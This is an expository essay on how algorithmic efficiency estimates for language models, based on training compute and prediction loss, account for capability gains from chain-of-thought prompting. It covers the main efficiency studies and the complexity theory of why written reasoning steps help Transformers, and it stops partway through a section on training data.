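# How algorithmic efficiency metrics capture capability gains from prompting and inference methods

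## Training compute, algorithmic progress and chain of thought

An algorithmic efficiency metric measures how much less computation a newer method needs than an older one to produce an AI system of a given ability. Forecasters use such metrics to separate progress that comes from using more computation in training from progress that comes from using it more efficiently. The metrics date from a period when most improvement happened during training. Some large improvements since then have come from how people use a finished model, and it is not obvious how an efficiency metric should count them.

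### Training, loss and accuracy

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It can have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers or more, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. In post-training, they adjust the weights further so that the model follows instructions or works through problems. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the network runs once for each token it adds to its reply to the user's prompt.

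Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens thus takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that report.

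Two common measures of the result are prediction loss and benchmark accuracy. Prediction loss is the average, over a fixed text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half and 2.30 if the probability was one tenth, so lower is better. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions on a fixed test that the model answers correctly. Accuracy depends on how the tester poses the question because it is usually based on text the model writes itself, whereas loss measures how well the model predicts text that somebody else wrote.

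Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Ho and colleagues start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that scaling cannot remove. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite text, and they shrink with diminishing returns as N and D grow.

Accuracy also tends to rise with scale, though less smoothly. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested three sizes of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems. With an ordinary prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 4.9% of the problems, the 62-billion-parameter model solved 9.6%, and the 540-billion-parameter model solved 17.9%.

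### Algorithmic progress as a shift of the curve

Anson Ho's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, starts from a graph of capability against training compute. The line slopes upward because more compute yields more capability. A better algorithm lets developers reach each level of capability with less compute, which shifts the whole line to the left. The field calls this shift algorithmic progress. Better training data also shifts the line to the left, so Ho prefers the term "software progress" for the two together.

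Suppose an old method reaches 60% on some test after 3 × 10²² FLOP of training, and a new one reaches 60% after 1 × 10²². The new method needs a third of the compute, so its efficiency gain is 3. Effective compute is the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. If the developer spends the full old budget on the new method, effective compute is 3 × (3 × 10²²) = 9 × 10²² FLOP, and the model should do as well as the old method would have done with that much training compute. If the budget also quadruples, effective compute grows 12-fold in total. Published estimates often express the efficiency gain as a rate. If this gain took two years to arrive, the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every 15 months.

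The number of points that a compute gain of 3 adds to the test score depends on the slope of the line. Suppose that with the old method, every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. Tripling compute then adds about 4.8 points, so the new method scores roughly 65% on the old budget. One can describe this improvement as using two thirds less compute at a fixed score, or as scoring 4.8 points more at fixed compute. Converting points back to a compute factor also requires the slope. If tenfold more compute added 20 points instead of 10, the same 4.8 points would count as a gain of only about 1.7.

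All of this assumes that progress shifts the line without changing its slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute, and its main estimates rely on this assumption. If it holds, the saving is the same factor for a small model and a huge one. If the line gets steeper, the saving grows with compute, and the gain is scale-dependent. A well-known candidate for such a gain is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), as Ho reports them for Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those training runs are tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers shouldn't be given too much weight. But the results do mean that a claim like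 "three times more efficient" is incomplete without the scale and the older method used for comparison.

The choice of units also affects which gains are counted. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described the same shifting curve in dollars. In his example, a twofold "compute multiplier" lowers the cost of a 40% score on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million. His multiplier includes running a model more efficiently on the same chips, and he notes that new hardware shifts the curve too, but a count of FLOP leaves out both effects.

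### The 44-fold fall, and what it left out

Computer scientists have long judged sorting algorithms by the number of operations they need to finish a given job. Hernandez and Brown (2020), two researchers at OpenAI, applied this approach to neural networks in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much training compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

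They trained open-source versions of about a dozen later networks and counted the compute each one used to reach AlexNet's accuracy. This is the FLOP per image, times the number of images in the dataset, times the number of passes through it. AlexNet took 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4, or 22 times fewer, and each pass needed about half as much arithmetic, which gives the paper's headline 44-fold reduction in compute. The compute needed for AlexNet-level accuracy had halved every 16 months. Over the same years, Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, gave a factor of 11.

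The figure depends on choices about how the networks are trained. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and the factor would have been 30 if its makers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also found that lowering the learning rate more smoothly often raised a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with little change in its final performance. Later work still supports the general pace. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) and estimated that effective compute doubled about every nine months, somewhat faster than the 16 months in the earlier paper.

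Hernandez and Brown made two choices that later metrics inherited. First, they counted training compute and not inference compute, because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what those systems cost to run. They did look briefly at inference on ImageNet and found similar rates of improvement. Second, they multiplied their efficiency gain by the growth in training compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency by their measure grew 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold. They interpreted this figure by imagining researchers scaling up the models of 2012 to the abilities of 2018 with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

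Hernandez and Brown did not think the 44-fold reduction in training compute captured the progress in image recognition. The measurement starts from AlexNet's accuracy, so it leaves out AlexNet's own contribution in reaching an accuracy that no earlier system had reached. Nobody tested how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it, and the experiment may have been too expensive to run. Their other example is DQN, an early program that learned to play Atari games. Scaling it up to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They suggest that new capabilities might represent 100-fold efficiency progress or more, and conclude that such capabilities are probably a larger part of progress than the gains anyone has measured.

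I don't think the text supports reading this as a claim that a new capability differs in kind from an efficiency gain.

They describe a new capability as an efficiency gain too large to observe, because the old method never reached that level of performance. Where a scaling law exists, researchers can extrapolate it to estimate the size of the gain. Sometimes the comparison yields only an astronomical number with little meaning, and they then advise looking at the whole curve instead. The figures of 100 and 1,000 are informed guesses, and the paper does not support either with measurements.

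### One question, with and without the reasoning

The gains described so far all come from training a model differently. With chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt to get models to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer.

Their illustration uses one worked example and one new question. The example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, with no reasoning. The new question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 instead of 9.

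In the other prompt, the researchers changed only the answer to the question about Roger, so that it showed the steps: he starts with 5, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Given the same cafeteria question, the model worked out that 23 − 20 = 3 apples remained after lunch, added the 6 new ones to get 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. Its reply had nearly forty words and symbols, compared with four before. Because the network runs once for every token, inference compute rose several-fold, while training compute did not change.

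With eight worked examples of this sort in the prompt, the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Wei and colleagues did no fine-tuning (further training), yet this was just above the previous best of 55%, which came from a model fine-tuned on such problems. The new prompt more than tripled PaLM's score, whereas moving from 62 to 540 billion parameters had not quite doubled it under the ordinary prompt. However, the version with 8 billion parameters fell from 4.9% to 4.1% with the new prompt.

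These results are from 2022, and the method is now dated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people had to write worked examples for each type of task. A short instruction to reason step by step can replace those examples, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) records that such instructions later superseded them. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write chains of thought without being asked. The 2022 experiment is still the clearest case for measuring gains from prompting separately from gains from training, because the model is the same before and after.

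Chain-of-thought prompting raises PaLM's score by 39 points without changing its weights or training compute, so its point on Ho's graph moves straight up. Because scores rise with training compute, researchers can also express this gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same score, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. But the prompting did not reduce the compute needed to train PaLM, and specialists treat such gains differently. Ho and colleagues exclude chain-of-thought prompting from their measure by definition. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho counts the first reasoning models as software progress but concedes that existing estimates don't fully capture post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists long reasoning at inference time among the changes that are important but "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

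## Efficiency measured by prediction loss, and why prompting does not appear in it

Forecasters still rely on an estimate of algorithmic progress based on prediction loss. Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this as one of its four estimates of efficiency progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the efficiency gain at roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, which is about the range implied by the uncertainty interval around the eight-month estimate. Prompting contributes nothing to this estimate because of how the measurement works.

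### From 231 models to one halving time

Ho and colleagues gathered published results for more than 400 language models on three standard test texts. Two of them, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, consist of Wikipedia articles, and the third is an older collection called the Penn Treebank. For 231 of the models they could find everything the analysis needed: the publication date, the number of parameters, the size of the training text, and the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. (A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20.)

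Newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so the task was to separate the two. They did this by adding time to the scaling law:

L = E + A/(N·e^(a·t))^α + B/(D·e^(b·t))^β

L, E, N and D mean the same as before. A and B set the size of the two errors, and α and β set how quickly those errors shrink. The new symbols are t, the number of years since a reference date, and a and b, the yearly rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. N·e^(a·t) is the effective number of parameters, and D·e^(b·t) is the effective amount of data. A model from a later year therefore performs as if it had more parameters and training data than it does.

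The estimate for b is 0.036/0.040, or 0.9 per year. Since e^0.9 is about 2.5, one token of training text was as effective as 2.5 tokens had been a year earlier. The estimate for a is 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06, so parameters became only 6% more effective each year. Compute is roughly 6ND, so the two factors multiply, and effective compute grew about 2.6-fold a year on a fixed budget. At that rate, required compute halves every 8.7 months. The paper's headline figure, a median over resampled versions of the data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3.

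Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, so these estimates don't establish that nearly all progress was in the use of data. When one rate comes out higher in a resampled dataset, the other comes out lower, and only their combined effect is reasonably well determined. The method also can't separate cleaner training text from algorithms that learn more from the same text.

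The headline halving time is fairly robust to the choice of formula, though not precise. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. The abstract of their conference version has a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. As a cruder check, they also picked an older model and measured how much less compute later models needed to match it. This gave a halving time of 5.9 months with GPT-2 as the target and 14.9 months with Megatron-LM.

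Small differences in a halving time compound into very large differences in the implied efficiency gain. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, while the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset contains no direct example of a saving that large, or even of a 10,000-fold one. Nobody has trained a 2014-style network on a 2023 budget or shown that a tiny modern model can match a huge old one.

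### Scoring text that somebody else wrote

When an evaluator measures loss on an existing article, they feed the model the article's actual token at every position, regardless of which token the model rated most likely, so the model never generates any text.

A chain of thought helps because it becomes part of the model's input, but a loss test gives the model no chance to write one. Suppose the test text reads, "The cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more, so it now has 9." The model has to assign a probability to "9" without first writing out the arithmetic. If that probability is 0.1, the loss on the token is 2.30. If the text had first stated that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the same model might give "9" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The intermediate steps still help in a loss test, but the writer of the text has to supply them.

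An evaluator could still put a prompt before the article, which would change the probabilities somewhat, as any extra context does. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly fall in loss from longer contexts could be 10–60% as large as the fall from algorithmic progress. But if the prompt tells the model to reason step by step, the model cannot do so, because it only assigns probabilities to the article's existing text and writes none of its own.

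The paper explicitly excludes chain-of-thought prompting and other "post-training enhancements", such as better fine-tuning techniques and search-based methods. It notes that these can significantly improve a finished model at tasks such as programming and mathematics. The eight-month estimate therefore covers only pre-training.

### Letting a model reason before each token

Is this a limit of the test or of loss itself? Loss only requires a probability for each next token, and nothing in its definition restricts how the model arrives at one. At every position, a model could write a hidden chain of thought, state its probabilities, discard the chain and go on to the next token. If x is the next token and z is a possible chain of thought, the probability to score is

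P(x | text) = Σ P(z | text) · P(x | text, z)

where the sum runs over all possible chains. In practice the evaluator would sample a few chains and average the probabilities that follow from them. Training compute stays the same, and the loss falls if the reasoning helps.

Researchers have trained language models to reason before predicting text. In *Quiet-STaR* (2024), Zelikman and colleagues trained a model to generate a short rationale at each token of ordinary internet text and use it to predict what follows. The rationales helped most on tokens that were hard to predict, and the model's score on GSM8K rose from 5.9% to 10.9% without any training on such problems. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong and colleagues had a model reason before guessing the next token and rewarded it for correct guesses, which made its guesses more accurate. Both methods involve further training, so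 neither isolates the effect of a prompt, and the second counts correct guesses, whereas Ho's measure uses probabilities. But both show that reasoning before predicting fixed text can improve a model's predictions.

The test protocol therefore excludes prompting, but it does not fully exclude inference methods. Ho and colleagues list differences in how the original papers measured perplexity, including test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting while it reads the test text, and stride, the distance the evaluator moves the text window between rounds of prediction. A shorter stride gives each token more context but uses more inference compute. They judge such differences too small to undermine the trend, because algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10% a year, more than a typical year's change in evaluation practices could explain.

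The same 10% can be used to estimate how little a revised protocol would achieve. Suppose that reasoning matters for one token in a hundred, and that it raises the probability of the right answer on those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9. Average loss then falls by about 0.022. A 10% fall in perplexity is a fall of 0.105 in loss, so the improvement would count as about two and a half months of algorithmic progress, or a compute saving of about 1.2-fold. On a test made up only of such tokens, the same model would go from mostly wrong to mostly right. The proportion of one in a hundred is invented, but averaging dilutes the gain wherever most of a text requires no reasoning. The test would also take a lot of compute. With 100 tokens of thought before each token of a 250,000-token text, the model would have to write 25 million tokens to produce one loss figure.

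### Whitfill's objection

The eight-month figure has another problem that would remain even if everyone agreed to leave prompting out. The formula makes the quality of methods depend only on the date, as if all developers in a given year had equally good ones. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the result because developers' methods differ in quality, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their own methods work in smaller experiments.

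To keep the algebra simple he ignores the parameter term and the irreducible loss. What remains is

ln L = ln B − β·(ln D + b·t + ε)

where ε is a developer's hidden advantage over the average for that year. Ho's team could observe D and t but not ε. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, a fit that omits ε attributes part of their advantage to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress comes out too low. The bias runs the other way if good methods let a developer win with less data. Whitfill finds both stories plausible. In simulations with the real dates and dataset sizes, he set true progress at 45% a year. With a correlation of 0.5 between hidden quality and data, the fit returned 16.5%. With a correlation of −0.5 it returned 93%. He warns that these magnitudes depend heavily on how much he assumed developers differ.

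β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays fixed, but 0.04 in Ho's fit. The rate of progress, b, has β in its denominator, so using the experimental value and keeping everything else the same would lower b from 0.9 to about 0.1. Data efficiency would then have grown by roughly 10% a year rather than 2.5-fold. Whitfill therefore claims that progress may be overstated by a factor of nine. He calls this a first-pass argument, and it deserves no more weight than that, because the two values of β could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the mismatch and suggested that it came from the range of their data, since about 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where rival scaling laws have similar slopes.

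In his Epoch AI essay, Ho concedes that Whitfill's objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still believes that required compute falls several-fold each year, partly because different estimates agree on rapid progress. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the published estimates he compares all come from observational data on existing models, and Whitfill's argument applies to almost all work of that kind. To address this, Ho prefers experiments in which the researcher assigns the algorithm and the compute.

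### Training old and new designs side by side

Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Unless otherwise noted, the figures here are from the paper's revised version.

They first ran ablations, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most components saved little. AdamW, a now-standard method of adjusting weights, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent. A newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The largest of these gains, a factor of 1.87, came from moving a normalisation step earlier in each layer.

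Multiplying such factors together overstates the total. Tested individually, four changes that separate a 2017-style Transformer from a modern one implied a combined efficiency gain of 3.55-fold, but together they produced only 1.33-fold. This is probably because one outdated part does more harm in a modern design than in an old one whose parts were all built to work together. From the older LSTM network to the modern Transformer, the separate factors multiplied to 21.7-fold, while the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Including estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs (networks that use only some of their parts for each token) brings the total to about 76-fold. Ho's trend implied a gain of 22,000-fold, about 290 times larger.

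Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family:

Modern Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)

C is training compute and 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Its compute-equivalent gain is the compute an LSTM would need to reach the same loss, found by solving the second equation, divided by the compute the Transformer used. A Transformer trained on 10¹⁵ FLOP reaches a loss of about 5.4, and an LSTM needs roughly 6 times as much compute to match it. For a Transformer trained on 10¹⁸ FLOP, the factor is about 90. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by roughly 2.4.

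Nearly all of the change in slope came with the switch away from LSTMs, because the 2017-style Transformer has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. The second scale-dependent gain came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models, but the 2022 Chinchilla study found that training data should grow about as fast as the model. Gundlach's team calculated the benefit from the published scaling laws, without training models.

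Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for frontier training in 2023. The curves then give efficiency gains of 352 times for replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7 times for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 times for everything that does not depend on scale. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two factors, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers or many small innovations could account for the difference, or that their exponents are slightly off.

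The last possibility is a serious one because the total depends so strongly on the exponents. The ICML 2026 programme's summary of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* still gives 6,930, where the revised paper gives 3,360. The revision also varies the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. The total then ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million if those values can change too. Ho, writing for Epoch AI about the first version, objected to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and that problem remains in the revision. The LSTM curve may also understate how well LSTMs scale. The field spent years learning how to scale Transformers and never made a comparable effort for LSTMs, so better settings at large scale could narrow the gap.

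### The choice of reference and the choice of scale

When gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the models' measured efficiency grows exponentially, by about 63% a year, even though nothing new is invented after the first model. If the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, the efficiency gain stays at a factor of 2, so the growth rate is zero.

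The line is flat only if the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs is constant, and it may not be. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies, one estimating a 7-fold advantage at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the advantage grows with compute. If so, the second baseline would also show some growth, and the numbers would change, but the underlying point about baselines would still hold.

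Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted innovations into compute-independent advances and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until the compute budget is large. They tested several of each on small GPT-style models. Three compute-independent changes together gave a 3.5-fold gain. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse, but the gap to the baseline closed as model size increased. This fits the theory, but no large benefit appeared at the sizes tested. A co-author, Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain historically, a figure that has to rely on the published literature.

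One of the three changes behind the 3.5 figure is FlashAttention, which, as Gundlach's team notes, makes training faster without altering the number of arithmetic operations. It should add nothing in a strict count of FLOP, so part of the 3.5 may reflect saved time rather than saved computation.

Estimates of the Transformer's own contribution show how much these choices matter.

| Source | Older method | Training compute | Gain |
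|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small runs | LSTM | about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9× (modern Transformer) |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Best earlier translation systems | about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 20–50× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolated | LSTM | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 352× |
| Ho and colleagues | Mixture of other designs | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2× (95% interval 3.3–45.7×) |

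The last row is the outlier, with the most compute and the smallest gain, because of the formula used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues assume that the Transformer lowers loss by the same proportion at every model size, and they estimate that proportion at 4.6%. Under that assumption, the gain barely changes with scale, rising from 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Their data could not settle whether progress shifts the curve or tilts it, because versions of the scaling law in which the exponents change over time predicted held-out models almost as well as the version they chose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges in its appendix that it had too few models to examine scale dependence. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested for a tilt using scores on the question-answering benchmark MMLU-Pro. The slope with respect to compute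 was higher in every later period than in the first, which ended in the third quarter of 2023, but none of the increases was statistically significant. This conflicts less than it may seem with Gundlach's experiments, which also found almost no change in slope among Transformers, because the field had moved to Transformers long before late 2022.

Forecasters do not yet know how fast efficiency would improve if developers stopped increasing training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two toy models. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. In the extreme alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further has no effect. The paper holds that Gundlach's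 results "show conclusively" that the first model is wrong. The results do make a constant multiplier hard to defend for the move from LSTMs to Transformers within the range tested, but the size of the effect at frontier scale is far less certain.

Forethought calculates a less extreme case from the first version's figures. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the gain at fixed compute comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, without which progress looks much slower still.

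Like the loss-based estimate they re-examine, these experiments exclude prompting and other inference methods. Sanderson's team considered only algorithms that act during training, and Josephson lists chain of thought and sampling several answers among the methods not analysed. Gundlach and colleagues leave out reasoning models and scaffolds. Forethought knows of no study that shows how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning on chains of thought varies with training compute. It suspects that the gain grows with scale, because a model has to succeed some of the time before training can reinforce its successes.

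## What chain of thought changes in a model's computation and data

Researchers have two main explanations for how a chain of thought helps a model whose weights stay the same. The first is about computation. A Transformer can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to produce a token, so writing out steps lets it do more of them before it answers. The second is about training data. Written steps let a model get from a question to an answer through facts it learned separately. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations about which problems a prompt will help with.

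### A fixed number of steps per token

A Transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes a new list to the next layer. The top layer's output determines the next token. The network does much of this work for all tokens at once, but a 60-layer network has only 60 rounds of processing in which one result can build on another. A longer input increases the amount of work in each round without increasing the number of rounds.

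The model can pass the top layer's result back to the bottom layer only as text. When it writes down an intermediate result, the text joins the input and can go through all 60 layers again. A chain of 100 tokens therefore allows up to about 6,000 rounds of computation in sequence. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this number the model's effective depth, which grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

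Tracking a shuffled row of cards shows the difference chain of thought makes. Five cards start in the order A B C D E, and a list of instructions rearranges them.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cards | B A C D E |
| Move the last card to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the second and third cards | E A B C D |
| Move the last card to the front | D E A B C |

To find which card is now at the front, a model that writes out the row after every instruction only has to apply one instruction to one row at a time, and it gets the answer D. A model that has to answer immediately must process the whole list in one pass through its layers. It can't just count how often each instruction occurs, because the order matters. Doing the second instruction before the first would give A E B C D instead of E B A C D.

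The network could take a shortcut by working in parallel, merging instructions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it merges 3 and 4 into another, and then merging the two results. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, but the network has a fixed number of layers.

Complexity theorists describe such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates and a polynomial number of gates, meaning one that grows no faster than some power of the input length. TC⁰ adds a gate that outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1, which makes counting possible. In NC¹ each gate has at most two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of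 the input length, as in the pairwise method for the cards. P contains every problem that an ordinary program can solve in a polynomial number of steps. Each class contains the one before it. Most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Feng and colleagues studied two problems, evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a system of linear equations, both modulo a prime number to avoid decimals. They assumed that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ and that the network stores each number in about log n bits, where n is the input length. They proved that no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer either problem directly at every length, even if its width grows as a power of n. But if the Transformer writes out the steps, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, with a width that does not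 depend on n. In their analysis, the obstacle to answering directly is how much calculation the network would have to do in parallel, rather than the total amount.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the length of the chain of thought affects what a transformer can compute.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a Transformer can solve |
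|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| In proportion to n | All regular languages, and some other problems |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve while reading the input once. The card problem is an example because five cards have 120 possible orders, so 120 states are enough. Merrill and Sabharwal's main construction lets a Transformer imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing t tokens. It assumes an idealised Transformer in which each attention head spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores all others, no token attends to itself, and the layers normalise their inputs slightly more flexibly than usual. The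 upper limits in the table hold with or without these assumptions.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use an assumption closer to real hardware, in which every number has a constant number of bits and the network rounds after each addition. Under that assumption, a fixed-depth Transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in AC⁰, so it can't tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s. If it writes T tokens before answering, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Each token records the output of one gate, which the network computes by looking up the gate's two inputs earlier in the sequence. This result allows a different network for each input length, with a width that grows as the logarithm of that length.

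The theorem about the cards does depend on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Li and colleagues rely on Barrington's 1986 proof that composing rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If the conjecture holds, a fixed-depth Transformer with about log n bits of precision therefore can't solve the card problem at every length by answering directly. A chain of thought about as long as the input is enough to solve it.

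These results all concern inputs that grow without limit, and in practice a model may reach the limits they describe only on very long inputs. If merging a pair of instructions took two layers, a 60-layer network could in principle merge 2³⁰ of them, about a billion, in one pass. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a large model loses track of 20 card instructions when it writes nothing down. A model reaches the limit much sooner on problems with no known parallel shortcut. Li and colleagues use the example of repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by another number. In general each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so a network that answers directly could manage only about as many squarings as its layers allow.

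### What training finds

A proof that a network can represent a solution means only that suitable weights exist. Training may never produce them, or may produce weights that work only on the training examples. To see what networks learn, Feng and colleagues trained small Transformers on a million examples for each of several tasks, either with the worked steps or with only the answers. Three-layer networks trained on the steps were almost perfect on arithmetic, equations and two other standard problems. For the hardest equations, this meant writing around 500 tokens without a mistake. Networks trained only on the answers mostly scored below 60%, even with as many as five layers.

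That comparison has a weakness, because the worked steps also contain more information to learn from. To address this, Li and colleagues trained other networks with what they call hints. These networks had to predict the same intermediate results but could not read them back as input. On the task of composing rearrangements of five objects, accuracy without a chain of thought was mostly about 20%, no better than picking one of five numbers at random. Only the networks that could read their own steps solved the task well. On addition modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, networks trained with hints did well at moderate lengths even with few layers. This is good evidence that reading the steps back, and not just seeing them during training, makes the difference on serial problems. However, the difference was largest in shallow networks, and today's language models are deep.

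These experiments also trained each network on the kind of chain it later had to write. A prompted language model hasn't been trained this way for most of the questions it receives. Feng and colleagues leave open how a prompt triggers the steps, and the circuit theorems can't be used to explain it, because it depends on what the model learned from its training text.

### Facts that rarely occur together

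A language model continues a text the way its training texts make likely. Some of those texts give only the answer after a question, as in a textbook's answer key, while others work through the solution step by step. Worked examples in the prompt, or an instruction to go step by step, make the second kind of continuation more likely.

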